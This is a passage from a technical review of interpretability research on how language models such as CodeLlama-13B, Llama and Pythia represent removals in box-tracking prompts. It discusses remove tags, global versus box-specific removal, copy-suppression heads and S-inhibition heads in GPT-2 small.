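Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found a similar gap in a different boxes task. Their prompts contained an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which names no item. The model processed the whole prompt as usual, but Wu and Shomali blocked its attention to the descriptions as it answered. Any correct answer then had to come from what the model had stored at the words of the swap instruction. Three unmodified models named the right item at most 6% of the time. With a small trained add-on that changed only how the model used the stored vectors, they were right 75% to 100% of the time.

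This qualifies the claim that models keep no running record. A swap instruction seems to leave enough information to recover the new contents of the boxes it names, even though the model hardly uses that information to answer. The record covers only the items an instruction names. In a second task, with assignments such as a = b + 1, the add-on could recover the values of a and b but not those of other variables. Wu and Shomali also caution that the add-on may compute the answer from the stored vectors instead of reading an answer already stored in them.

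They found that the unmodified model uses the stored information mainly to determine where to attend. When they replaced the stored vectors for a = b + 1 with those for a = c + 1, Llama-3.1-8B gave the value of c plus one in 64% of cases, compared with less than 1% without the replacement. In the unmodified model, this information was stored at the name "b" in the instruction. The remove tag also sits on a name inside an instruction, but the information here helps the model find a value rather than avoid one.

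Tang and colleagues' experiments don't quite establish their conclusion that only the tag at the item name has a causal effect. They would have found the same results if attention heads copied the tag from "jar" to the "2" that follows, and either tag alone were enough to keep "jar" out of the answer. Deleting the tag at "2" would then change nothing, because the one at "jar" would remain. Deleting the tag at "jar" in an early layer would prevent the copy from forming, so both would be gone and "jar" would return to the answer.

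A further intervention could settle this by deleting the tag at "jar" but resetting the vector at "2" to its value from the normal run. If the model still left the jar out, the copy at the box number would be sufficient. There is some reason to expect a weak effect, since items removed from the queried box lose more rank than items removed elsewhere. Tang's group take this as a sign of a box-specific mechanism that is too weak to determine the answer.

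They suggest that models make errors in long prompts partly because tags weaken as the text goes on, and that writing out intermediate steps helps because it shortens the stretch over which the model depends on the tags. But the tag that weakens is at the box number, and they found no effect for removals when they intervened there. The tag at the item name does have an effect, but it stays about as strong throughout. The explanation is more plausible for PUT, where the box number matters.

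It is also unclear what deleting the tag does. If the tag is a trace of the verb, deleting it may turn "Remove the jar" into an ordinary second mention of the jar, which could by itself raise the jar's score.

### The unknown next step

Deleting the tag shows that something later in the network depends on the vector at "jar", but it doesn't show which component does or how that component affects the logits.

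To find the next step, Tang and colleagues looked for the kind of signal that PUT relies on. The heads in the PUT circuit pass along an item's position in the list rather than the word itself. A removal might work the same way, by passing along that the first or second item in the box is gone.

Suppose a box contains an orange and an apple, in that order, and the instruction removes the apple. The right answer is "orange". Tang's group replaced activations in the instruction with those from a prompt that removed the first item. If the tag passes on the removed item's position, the model should treat the first item, the orange, as removed and answer "apple".

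They patched the item name, the box number, the full stop and the whole instruction, in single layers and in ranges of layers. Patching the whole instruction worked best, but it changed the answer as predicted in only about 15% of 200 prompts for CodeLlama-13B. The effect peaked around layer 13, close to where positional information had its effect in the PUT circuit. Some positional information about the removal therefore seems to be present, but it can't be the main signal.

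Besides the item's position in the list, the vector at the second "jar" contains information about the word itself, which a later head could use instead. Testing such possibilities is harder than tracing PUT, because the effect of a removal is the absence of an answer. Suitable pairs of prompts are also hard to construct, as Tang's group point out, because changing the items often produces an instruction to remove something that isn't there.

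The component that uses the remove tag remains unidentified, and work on swaps doesn't reveal it. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg found that 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of their swap questions, compared with 100% for the whole model. But after a swap, the model can find the new item by following the link from one box to the other, and it doesn't choose the old item because those heads no longer attend to it. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", there is no link to another box, and the description of Box 2 still leads to both the clock and the jar. Oh and Demberg leave removal to future work, and Wu and Shomali tested only swaps, assignments and other tasks without removals. The evidence for the remove tag therefore still comes from the original experiments on CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

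## Whether removal is tied to the box or applies everywhere

In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the item comes before the box number, so the vector at "jar" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name Box 2 or Box 5. A remove tag at "jar" can mark the jar as removed but can't record which box the instruction names. If the answer depends on that tag alone, removal is global, and the model avoids "jar" whichever box the question is about. Local removal lowers the item's logit only for the box named in the instruction. This requires a signal that combines the item with the box, which can't exist before the model reaches the box number.

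Tang and colleagues argue for global removal, mainly because deleting the tag worked at the item's name but not at the box number. Their probes detected the removal at both, so the model seems to have the information that local removal would require.

The original boxes dataset can't show whether removal is tied to the box or applies everywhere, because it never uses one name for two items and never brings a removed item back. Once the jar is removed from Box 2, "jar" is a wrong answer for all seven boxes, so a model answers correctly whether it drops the jar from Box 2 or from the whole scenario. Moves don't distinguish the two accounts either, because a model with a global tag can still name a moved item if the signal for its new box outweighs the tag.

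### Prompts on which the two accounts disagree

Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new types of prompt. The examples below follow their templates but have fewer boxes and use the item names from above.

| Prompt type | Example | Correct answer | Answer under global removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The clock is in Box 2, the jar is in Box 4. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 4 contains | the jar | anything but the jar |
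| Two items with one name | The jar is in Box 2, the clock and the jar are in Box 4. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 4 contains | the clock and the jar | the clock |
| Returned item | The clock is in Box 2, the jar is in Box 4. Remove the jar from Box 4. Put the jar into Box 2. Box 2 contains | the clock and the jar | the clock |

They generated 300 prompts of each type, all with at least one item in the queried box, and had CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B write full answers. The failure rate is the share of answers that left out the item as if the instruction had removed it everywhere. The last column shows the share of failures in which deleting the remove tag restored the item to the answer.

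| Prompt type | Model | Failure rate | Recall | Precision | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Two items with one name | CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Returned item | CodeLlama-13B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
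| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

With one exception, the models often dropped an item that was still in the box, as global removal predicts. The prompts with two jars are the cleanest test because the instruction makes sense and the correct answer is clear. On these prompts, the models still omitted the jar in 56% and 27% of cases.

Removal from the wrong box produced more failures, but they are harder to interpret. Nobody can remove the jar from Box 2 if it is in Box 4, so a cooperative reader might decide the speaker got the number wrong and take the jar out of Box 4. Tang and colleagues tested only models on these prompts, so it isn't clear how many people would give the answer the researchers count as correct.

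CodeLlama-13B's recall and precision suggest that it was dropping items and not just getting more confused. On all three new types, its recall was lower and its precision higher than on ordinary removals (0.83 and 0.54). Part of the precision gain is automatic, because naming the jar is an error after an ordinary removal but correct in the new types.

For returned items, however, the smaller model's failures may have little to do with removal. On prompts with a single PUT and no removal, CodeLlama-13B usually named either the items from the description or those from the PUT sentence, but rarely both. Its recall was 0.66 and its precision 0.91, close to the 0.61 and 0.85 for returned items. A model that does this will often answer just "the clock" after "Put the jar into Box 2", whether or not an earlier sentence removed the jar. The comparison is rough because the boxes in the PUT prompts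 held more items on average. A direct control would remove a different item, then put a new one into Box 2.

### Deleting the tag after a failure

If the remove tag causes these failures, deleting it should restore the missing item. Tang and colleagues deleted the tag at the item's name, as in their earlier experiment, on the prompts where a model had failed. This restored the item in 59% to 74% of cases for the wrong-box and two-jar prompts. The result is also evidence against the simpler explanation that the model avoids "jar" because the name occurs several times, since the deletion leaves every mention in place.

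The repair rates are probably somewhat too high, because each one comes from the layer that worked best, and Tang and colleagues don't mention using separate prompts to choose that layer. They also intervened only on failures, so the rates don't measure how many correct answers the same deletion would make wrong.

The deletion also does not turn global removal into local removal. In the two-jar prompt, it makes the model correctly name the jar in Box 4. If the question were about Box 2, the same deletion would presumably bring back the jar that the instruction removed. Someone using this repair would have to know in advance which box the question was about.

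For returned items, the repair rates were 0.24 and 0.50. The second rate is based on only two to four failures (a failure rate of 0.01 in 300 prompts), so the deletion must have fixed either one of two or two of four.

Tang and colleagues attribute the low success on returned items to the order of the operations. They argue that the model has to work out that the PUT came after the removal, and that deleting a tag can't help with that. But if the deletion works, the removal no longer counts, so only the description and the PUT remain and the model has no order to work out. It should then name the jar about as often as in the other prompts. A simpler explanation for the low rate is CodeLlama-13B's habit of naming either the described items or the added ones.

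### A global tag, a local mechanism, or both

A purely global tag could produce a failure rate below 100%, because CodeLlama-13B sometimes lists the removed item even in ordinary prompts. To tell whether removal is tied to the box, we need to know whether the model omits the jar more often when the instruction names the right box than when it names the wrong one. Tang and colleagues report only the wrong-box rate in a form that allows this comparison.

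Changing one token in their wrong-box prompts would make a good test. The jar would start in Box 4, the question would be about Box 4, and the instruction would be either "Remove the jar from Box 4" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The jar has the same logit before either instruction, both prompts mention it equally often, and the vector at "jar" in the instruction is identical. Any difference in the jar's final logit must come from the box number or the words after it. If removal were purely global, the final logit should be the same in both prompts, apart from any effect of repeating the queried box's number.

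The evidence so far slightly favours a global tag together with a weaker mechanism tied to the box, which is also how Tang and colleagues interpret it. The larger loss of rank for items removed from the queried box supports this account, but it has other possible explanations. The larger model's results also fit, since it still named the jar in Box 4 in 73% of the two-jar prompts. But it could have done so without any removal tied to the box if the link between that jar and Box 4 was strong enough to outweigh a global tag.

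Models can make updates that depend on the box. In their swap task, Oh and Demberg replaced the attention pattern of one group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B with the pattern from a prompt whose answer was at a different place in the list. This raised the logit of the item at that place in the original prompt by 6.79. When the new pattern came from a prompt with different items but the same arrangement of boxes, the logit of that prompt's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore select a place in the list, not a particular item. The model has to use the boxes in this task because a swap instruction doesn't name the items, but a removal instruction does, so the model could follow a rule that ignores the box.

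Llama-3.1-70B's near-perfect score on returned items shows that the model doesn't use a removal tag that nothing can override. It doesn't show that removal is tied to the box. The model could be behaving as if each item name had a single status, present or removed, set by the latest instruction about it. "Put the jar into Box 2" would then cancel the earlier removal, and the model would answer correctly. It would still fail on the two-jar prompts, because one status can't be right for both jars, and on removals from the wrong box. This roughly matches the model's failure rates, which are 27% on the two-jar prompts, 49% on removals from the wrong box and 1% on returned items.

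The model could get the same score without taking the order of the instructions into account, if PUT always outweighed REMOVE. Reversing the two sentences would test this, since the jar should be absent after "Put the jar into Box 2. Remove the jar from Box 2." Asking about Box 4, which the jar has left, would test for the single status. If returning the jar to the scenario made "jar" a likely answer for Box 4 again, the removal was not tied to that box.

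### Deletion in newer models

CodeLlama-13B dates from 2023 and Llama-3.1-70B from 2024. Several more recent tests address parts of the question, but none repeats the three prompt types. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored near ceiling even on the most complex stories. But objects only change location in those stories, and the questions ask where an object is. The object's name is never the answer, so a tag that suppressed it would not hurt performance.

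Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to update sets of permissions or inventory items without writing out any steps. About 64% of the answers were correct, but the scores don't separate mistakes about removals from other mistakes.

Newer models can still fail to work out the current state from a long series of updates. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state directly. In a simpler task, where the text repeatedly assigned a new value to the same variable, 331 of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B were values that had since been replaced. In these errors, old information persists after an update, unlike in global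 removal, where an update affects more than it should.

Requests to forget something offer a closer parallel. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built long conversations in which a user asks an assistant to forget particular facts. In tests that put the whole conversation in the prompt, when the user later supplied a new fact of the same kind, GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly in 98.2% of cases and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in all of them. These results resemble the larger Llama model's success with returned items, but the task is easier because the new fact differs from the deleted one.

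The same models scored only 73.3% and 46.0% on facts that the user had not asked them to forget. An answer earned credit only if the model also got it right in a copy of the conversation without the request. In 66 of its 81 failures, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replied that it didn't have the information. These replies withheld unrelated facts, so deletion was again too broad, but not because of a shared name. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, which used 2,000 dialogues, found that models with stronger memory were not correspondingly better at disregarding what they should forget.

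Withdrawing a rule seems easier. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), the user revoked or changed a rule, and seven models kept following the old one in only 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers added an outdated list of active rules to the prompt, the number rose to 26. Restating the old rule usually overrode its withdrawal, much as putting the jar back overrode its removal in Llama-3.1-70B.

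## Heads that write against a token already in the text

Tang and colleagues did not find the component that uses the remove tag. An obvious candidate is a negative head that attends from the final "the" to "jar" and lowers the logit of "jar". Researchers have found negative heads in other tasks, but the best-studied one lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to copy, even when that token is correct.

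### Negative heads in two earlier tasks

Wang and colleagues found negative heads while tracing how GPT-2 small answers "Mary" and not "John" in the names task, indirect object identification. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt with three unrelated names. Patching a few heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". These name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Patching two other heads increased the preference, so those heads normally reduce it. Wang's group called them negative name mover heads. They are L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), counting from zero.

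To see what these heads write, the researchers took the vector for a name from early in the network and computed what each head would output if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so the negative heads write something close to the opposite of a copy.

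"John" corresponds to the removed jar, but the negative heads mainly lower the logit of "Mary". GPT-2 small avoids saying "John" largely because a set of inhibition heads acts on the name movers. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge. Hedging would limit the loss from confident mistakes, since training loss rises as the model gives less probability to the word that actually follows.

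Also in 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al.) described a second kind of negative head. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its logit. The negative heads respond to the same pattern but lower the logit of "B". Later work calls them anti-induction heads.

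### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained both findings with one mechanism. They studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a reproduction of the web text that GPT-2 learned from, and described its main role in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the last word back to the earlier "love".
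3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the names task, the name movers supply the early prediction "Mary", and L10H7 lowers it, though not by enough to change the answer. In repeated text, L10H7 lowers a prediction supplied by induction heads. If one mechanism causes both behaviours, heads that strongly lower the expected token in one task should also do so in the other. Among heads from several model families that lowered the expected token in both tasks, the two effects were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score on each.

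The mechanism can improve predictions on ordinary text. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the early layers predict "Adobe", L10H7 lowers that token's logit, and the actual next word is "passwords". McDougall's group sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were present: a token from the text was among the top ten predictions at the head's input, was one of the two tokens that received the most attention, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

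The head improved predictions on average, but it made almost as many worse as it made better.

### Evidence from the weights

Examples show what a head does on particular texts. McDougall's group also examined the head's weight matrices, which are the same for every text.

One test calculated, for each token in the vocabulary, what L10H7 would add to every logit if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "the", and rarely nouns. In real text, when the head gave a word more than a tenth of its attention, that word was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. Often the logit of a closely related word fell even further, as when the head attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison" most.

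Another calculation concerns where L10H7 attends. When the vector at the current position predicts exactly one token, the head would attend most to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small uses the same stored vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might just attend to earlier copies of the current word. But when McDougall's group replaced the predicted token's vector with the one that represents the same token as an input, the match was much weaker, so L10H7 responds far more to the word the model is about to produce than to the word it has just read.

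Real queries, however, contain more than a prediction. The researchers recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that predicts each token, and left its output alone. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect on the model's output, or 61% when they allowed for related word forms and fitted a correction for each token. They could not say what the rest of the query represents, although the name movers write part of it in the names task. L10H7 therefore responds to some information besides the prediction. This unexplained part is interesting for removal, because a head that responded only to predictions could not use the information that someone had taken the jar away.

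### What the 76.9% figure measures

McDougall and colleagues say that copy suppression explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect. They measured this by replacing the head with a reduced version that can do little besides copy suppression.

They split the head's output into one part for each word it attends to. From each part, they kept only the component along that word's unembedding vector (for example, the part for "love" along the vector for "love"), and only if it was negative. The reduced head can therefore lower the logit of a word it attends to but can't raise it, and it has no other intended effect on the output. They did this only for the 5% of words in the text that the model was already predicting most strongly, according to the logit lens, and replaced the parts for all other words with an average.

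To compare outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the normal model gives token *i* the probability p(i) and the altered model gives it q(i), the divergence is

D = Σ p(i) log( p(i) / q(i) ),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They averaged D over OpenWebText twice: once with the reduced head in place, and once with the whole of the head's direct contribution to the logits replaced by its average. The share explained is

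1 − D(reduced head) / D(head averaged out) = 0.769.

For example, if averaging out the head changes the output by 0.100 on this scale, the reduced head leaves a change of about 0.023. The 76.9% figure covers one head's direct effect. It leaves out the head's effect through later layers, which is the smaller part of its effect on the loss. The figure doesn't mean that the head performs copy suppression 76.9% of the time, or that it does 76.9% of the suppression in GPT-2 small.

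The share also depends on the measure. It was 82% when measured by the average change in loss instead of the divergence, and 45% when measured by the average size of the change, so that increases and decreases could not cancel. The test is also lenient. Although L10H7 scored highest, the same reduction preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, most of which would not be called negative. The weights are better evidence that L10H7 suppresses what it attends to, and the 76.9% is best read as a sign that this is its main function.

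### Pythia's early preference for the repeated name

McDougall's group did not know why negative heads form. One of their suggestions was that early heads learn to copy naively and negative heads then develop to correct them. They proposed looking at checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed both processes through training, using the names task and the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each. Their main results are for the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

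Early in training, these models do worse than chance. At their lowest point, within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps, they scored "Mary" above "John" on only 32%, 29% and 36% of prompts. The 160M model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so its general skill was not declining. Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip in all nine further 160M training runs they checked, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. The dip also persisted with new names, hand-written sentences and two-token names. It concerns only how the models rank the two names against each other. On almost 99% of prompts, the 160M model's top prediction at this stage was neither name.

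Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to heads that copy the repeated name. They used one set of prompts to choose heads whose replacement helped "Mary", 21 of 144 in the 160M model, and tested those heads on another set. They replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name repeats, because output from a single other prompt could carry a name of its own and improve the score merely by giving "John" a new competitor. Replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models.

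A higher logit difference might only mean that "John" had fallen and some unrelated name had taken over. As a stricter measure, they compared "Mary" with the stronger of two rivals, "John" and a third name that the prompt does not contain:

margin = logit(Mary) − max( logit(John), logit(third name) ).

The margin also rose in every model, but in the 1B model the uncertainty interval included zero. In that model, the heads clearly favour "John" over "Mary", but it is less certain that replacing the heads raises "Mary" relative to names in general.

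These tests show that the heads do harm, but don't prove that they copy. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin left the prompt unchanged and replaced only the value vectors that the heads receive from the first "John" with those from a prompt that had a different name in that position. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads copy whichever name is in that position.

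The test also used 200 comparison sets, made up of other heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. In the released 160M model, replacing these sets changed the logit difference by at most 0.06, while replacing the chosen heads on the same prompts changed it by 1.09. In a separately trained 160M model, the best comparison set did almost as well as the chosen one (0.316 against 0.319), so the chosen heads stand out less in that model.

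### The later growth of a suppressing head

In the fully trained models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced one head at a time with its average output and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for "Mary". In all three models, this head attends from the last word to the second "John" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "John". Unlike L10H7 in GPT-2 small, it lowers the logit of the wrong answer.

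They then followed the same head back through training. In the finished 160M model, it places 93% of its attention on the second "John". When the model's performance was at its lowest, the head placed less than 1% there and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. A thousand steps later, as performance recovered, the head's attention to the second "John" had reached 85%. Copying was therefore already hurting performance when suppression had barely begun.

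Researchers tested whether what the head learned later could repair the early model by copying the finished head's weights into the same head of the early checkpoint. They changed nothing else and let the early model compute the head's output itself.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the lowest point | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| After transplanting the suppressing head | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
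| At the end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35% | 68% | 41% |
| Share recovered by transplanting eight other heads | −5% | 11% | 6% |

The share recovered is the gain from the transplant divided by the total gain from the lowest point to the end of training. For the 160M model, it is (0.85 + 0.75) / (3.79 + 0.75), or 35%. Transplanting one head moves the model from preferring "John" to preferring "Mary" in most prompts, with accuracies of 69%, 89% and 81%.

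The last row of the table shows that finished weights are not enough by themselves to help. The eight other heads were chosen at random, excluding the suppressing head and the strongest writers of the correct name. Training changed what the suppressing head does, including where it attends, and didn't just strengthen its output. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by sixteen, the 160M model was still right on only 36% of prompts.

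The suppressing head explains only part of the preference for the correct name, because other heads also raise that name's logit. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average in the fully trained 160M model cut the logit difference by 2.66, but the model still preferred "Mary" on 78% of prompts, and the 1B model did so on 99%. In the 410M model, transplanting the eight heads that most strongly raise the correct name's logit along with the suppressing head increased the share recovered from 68% to 88%.

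Dahiya and Blondin also located where in the prompt the change takes place. They replaced the residual stream at the second "John", over a few early layers, with random vectors of the same length. This improved the logit difference by 0.92 in the early 160M model and lowered it by 4.13 in the finished model. Vectors from a matching prompt with another name in that place gave nearly the same results, +0.95 and −4.12, so the effect comes from losing what the model had stored at the second "John", and the identity of the new name makes little difference. The stored information pushes the early model toward the wrong name but helps the finished model avoid it. At the other positions they tested, replacement either helped at both stages or hurt at both.

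A linear probe could detect from this vector whether the name had occurred before. Subtracting the probe's direction in the early model was meant to remove the cause of the errors, but accuracy fell from 32% to 29%. Deleting the removal signal that a probe had found at the box number also didn't have the expected effect.

The order of events fits the suggestion that suppression develops to correct naive copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also produce this order, and that telling the two explanations apart would require changing how copying develops and measuring the effect on suppression.

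### Larger and newer models

L10H7 belongs to a small model. In the version of *Copy Suppression* published in 2024, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues also tested larger models. They found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models with over six billion parameters and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Individual heads in Llama-2 had much smaller effects, which suggests that copy suppression is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. In the names task, they found no division into positive and negative heads in Llama-2.

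Most of the removal experiments use CodeLlama-13B, which is Llama-2-13B with further training on code. Given the Llama-2-13B result, a single strong negative head for removed items would be surprising in CodeLlama-13B, but many weak ones would be compatible with both sets of results.

Dahiya and Blondin repeated parts of their analysis on other models. In two GPT-2 models from another group, a suppressing head again developed after the early harm from repetition, though a different one in each. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B and in OLMo-1B, the information at the second "John" changed from harmful to helpful during training, as in the smaller models. They did not trace a suppressing head in these three models, and inhibition heads could produce the same change.

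*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that when a prompt negates a word such as "Europe", attention in the middle layers suppresses related tokens such as "Europeans", though this happens less often than the promotion of alternatives. This direct suppression is closer to removal than copy suppression is, because it responds to an instruction-like word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts to suppress a concept slightly reduce average attention to it, while some middle-layer heads attend to it more than they do after a plain mention. A negative head would behave this way, but so would a head that copies the concept, so telling them apart requires measuring what the heads write.

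### What could direct such a head to the removed item

In a boxes prompt, "jar" and "clock" are both in the text and both candidates for the next token, but "clock" is the right answer. A head that suppresses whatever the model is about to copy would lower both logits, and would lower the leading candidate's more. If other components had already put "clock" ahead, copy suppression would act mainly against "clock", just as L10H7 acts against "Mary". On its own, it would tend to narrow the gap between the two items. The head needs some other input that identifies which item the instruction removed.

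Repetition could be part of the cue for which item to suppress. "Jar" occurs twice and "clock" once, and the suppressing head in Pythia attends to the second mention of a name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 93% to 68% in the 160M model. The head's attention therefore depends partly on information about repetition that reaches it through other components. But repetition can't be the whole cue, because a moved item also occurs twice and may be a correct answer.

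The remove tag is a more specific cue. It sits at the second "jar", the counterpart of the position where the Pythia head attends. If the tag made a negative head attend to that word, the head would lower the logit of "jar" but not that of "clock". Deleting the tag would then bring "jar" back, as it does. This would also explain why removal seems to apply everywhere. What such a head writes depends on the word it attends to, so it would lower "jar" whichever box the question is about, even when a second jar is still in Box 4. However, an inhibition head that responded to the same tag could produce all of these results, so they are not evidence that the negative head exists.

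Alternatively, information about the removed item could reach the final "the" before the negative head acts and become part of that head's query. L10H7's query contains something beyond the model's prediction, but nobody has linked that part to instructions or to the state of a box.

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 comes after most of the heads whose predictions it suppresses. In CodeLlama-13B, however, the heads that raise an item's logit are in the later layers, which leaves few layers for a head that depends on their output. A head that responded to the tag would not need to come after them. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a head in toy list-sorting models that attended to the same tokens as the main copying head and wrote against them. The two heads worked in parallel, so it could not receive the copying head's output, and it served mainly to adjust that head's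 predictions.

The strongest hint of negative heads in the boxes task itself comes from Tang and colleagues' PUT experiment on Gemma-2-2B. They replaced each head outside the circuit for the described item with its average, and counted how often that item was among the top two tokens, since two answers were correct. The circuit alone did better than the whole model, so some of the outside heads seem to suppress the item. Tang and colleagues compared these heads to the negative name movers.

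That comparison is apt in one respect, because the suppressed item is a correct answer. If Gemma-2-2B has such heads, they behave like L10H7, and nothing suggests that they respond to removal. Another possible explanation for the result is that a rival pushed the item out of the top two. A frequent rival on these prompts was "key", which Gemma-2-2B gave in about 15% of its answers, apparently because "contains the key" is such a common phrase. Averaging out the heads that favour "key" would raise the described item's rank without removing any suppression.

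Measuring the item's own logit and each head's direct contribution to it would help to distinguish these explanations. Tang's group may already have the data to pick out candidate heads. In building their circuits, they scored every head by its effect on the item and discarded the heads whose effect had the opposite sign from the ones they kept. Scoring heads the same way on removal prompts, with "jar" as the item, would be a place to start. Their search for a removal circuit tested whether the instruction passes on the item's position in the list, but a head that attends to the tagged word and writes against it would not need that information.

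## Heads that steer attention away from the item

A model can also avoid naming a removed item without any component directly lowering that item's logit. The heads that copy answers raise the logit of whatever they attend to, so they no longer boost "jar" if something turns their attention elsewhere. This is the main way GPT-2 small avoids predicting "John" in the names task, where researchers have traced the mechanism in detail.

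### From the repeated name to the copying heads

An attention head sets its weight on an earlier position by comparing two vectors, a query computed at the current position and a key computed at the earlier one. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the key at the first "John" can't reflect the repetition, which comes later. If the repetition makes a head attend less to that word, it must do so through the query. Wang and colleagues found a route with three steps:

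1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads do much the same by attending to the word after it.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and bring this information to the last position. They are L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10.
3. The name mover heads compute their queries from the vector at the last position. They now attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name.

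Wang's group traced the route backward from the output using path patching. After finding the name movers, they patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, one head at a time. Patching any of four heads clearly reduced the preference for "Mary", and patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention toward the first "John". Applying the same procedure to these four heads' value vectors led back to the duplicate token and induction heads.

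The inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To test which, Wang's group replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the name, the position or both were wrong for the original prompt. The table gives the resulting logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".

| Information about the name | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
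| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The sum 2.31P + 0.99T fits these values fairly well. P is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or reversed name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the position signal more narrowly, as whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

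The route starts from repetition, so repeating the right answer disrupts it. When Wang's group inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, GPT-2 small predicted "John" over "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. A second mention of "John" in the same place did not have this effect. With the extra "Mary" inserted, the inhibition heads also attended to that name's second mention. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar cause for 137 wrong answers in the names task. Feeding only the altered output of the inhibition heads into the name movers' queries made the circuit predict the wrong name on 120 of those prompts.

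### A narrow channel between layers

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each head can write to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that much of the inhibition signal needs only one dimension per head.

They looked for it in the weights, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes:

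C = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖).

Here W₁ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, W₂ is the matrix that determines where the later head attends, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The score was too noisy to be useful when computed on whole matrices. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The Merullo group therefore split each matrix into simpler pieces with the singular value decomposition,

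W = Σ sₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Each of the 64 pieces reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction, with strength sₖ. When the pieces were scored separately, one piece of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to the name mover L9H9. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces, and the connection from the duplicate token head L3H0 to the inhibition heads used two pieces. No comparable channel appeared between previous token heads and induction heads, so not all heads communicate through so few pieces.

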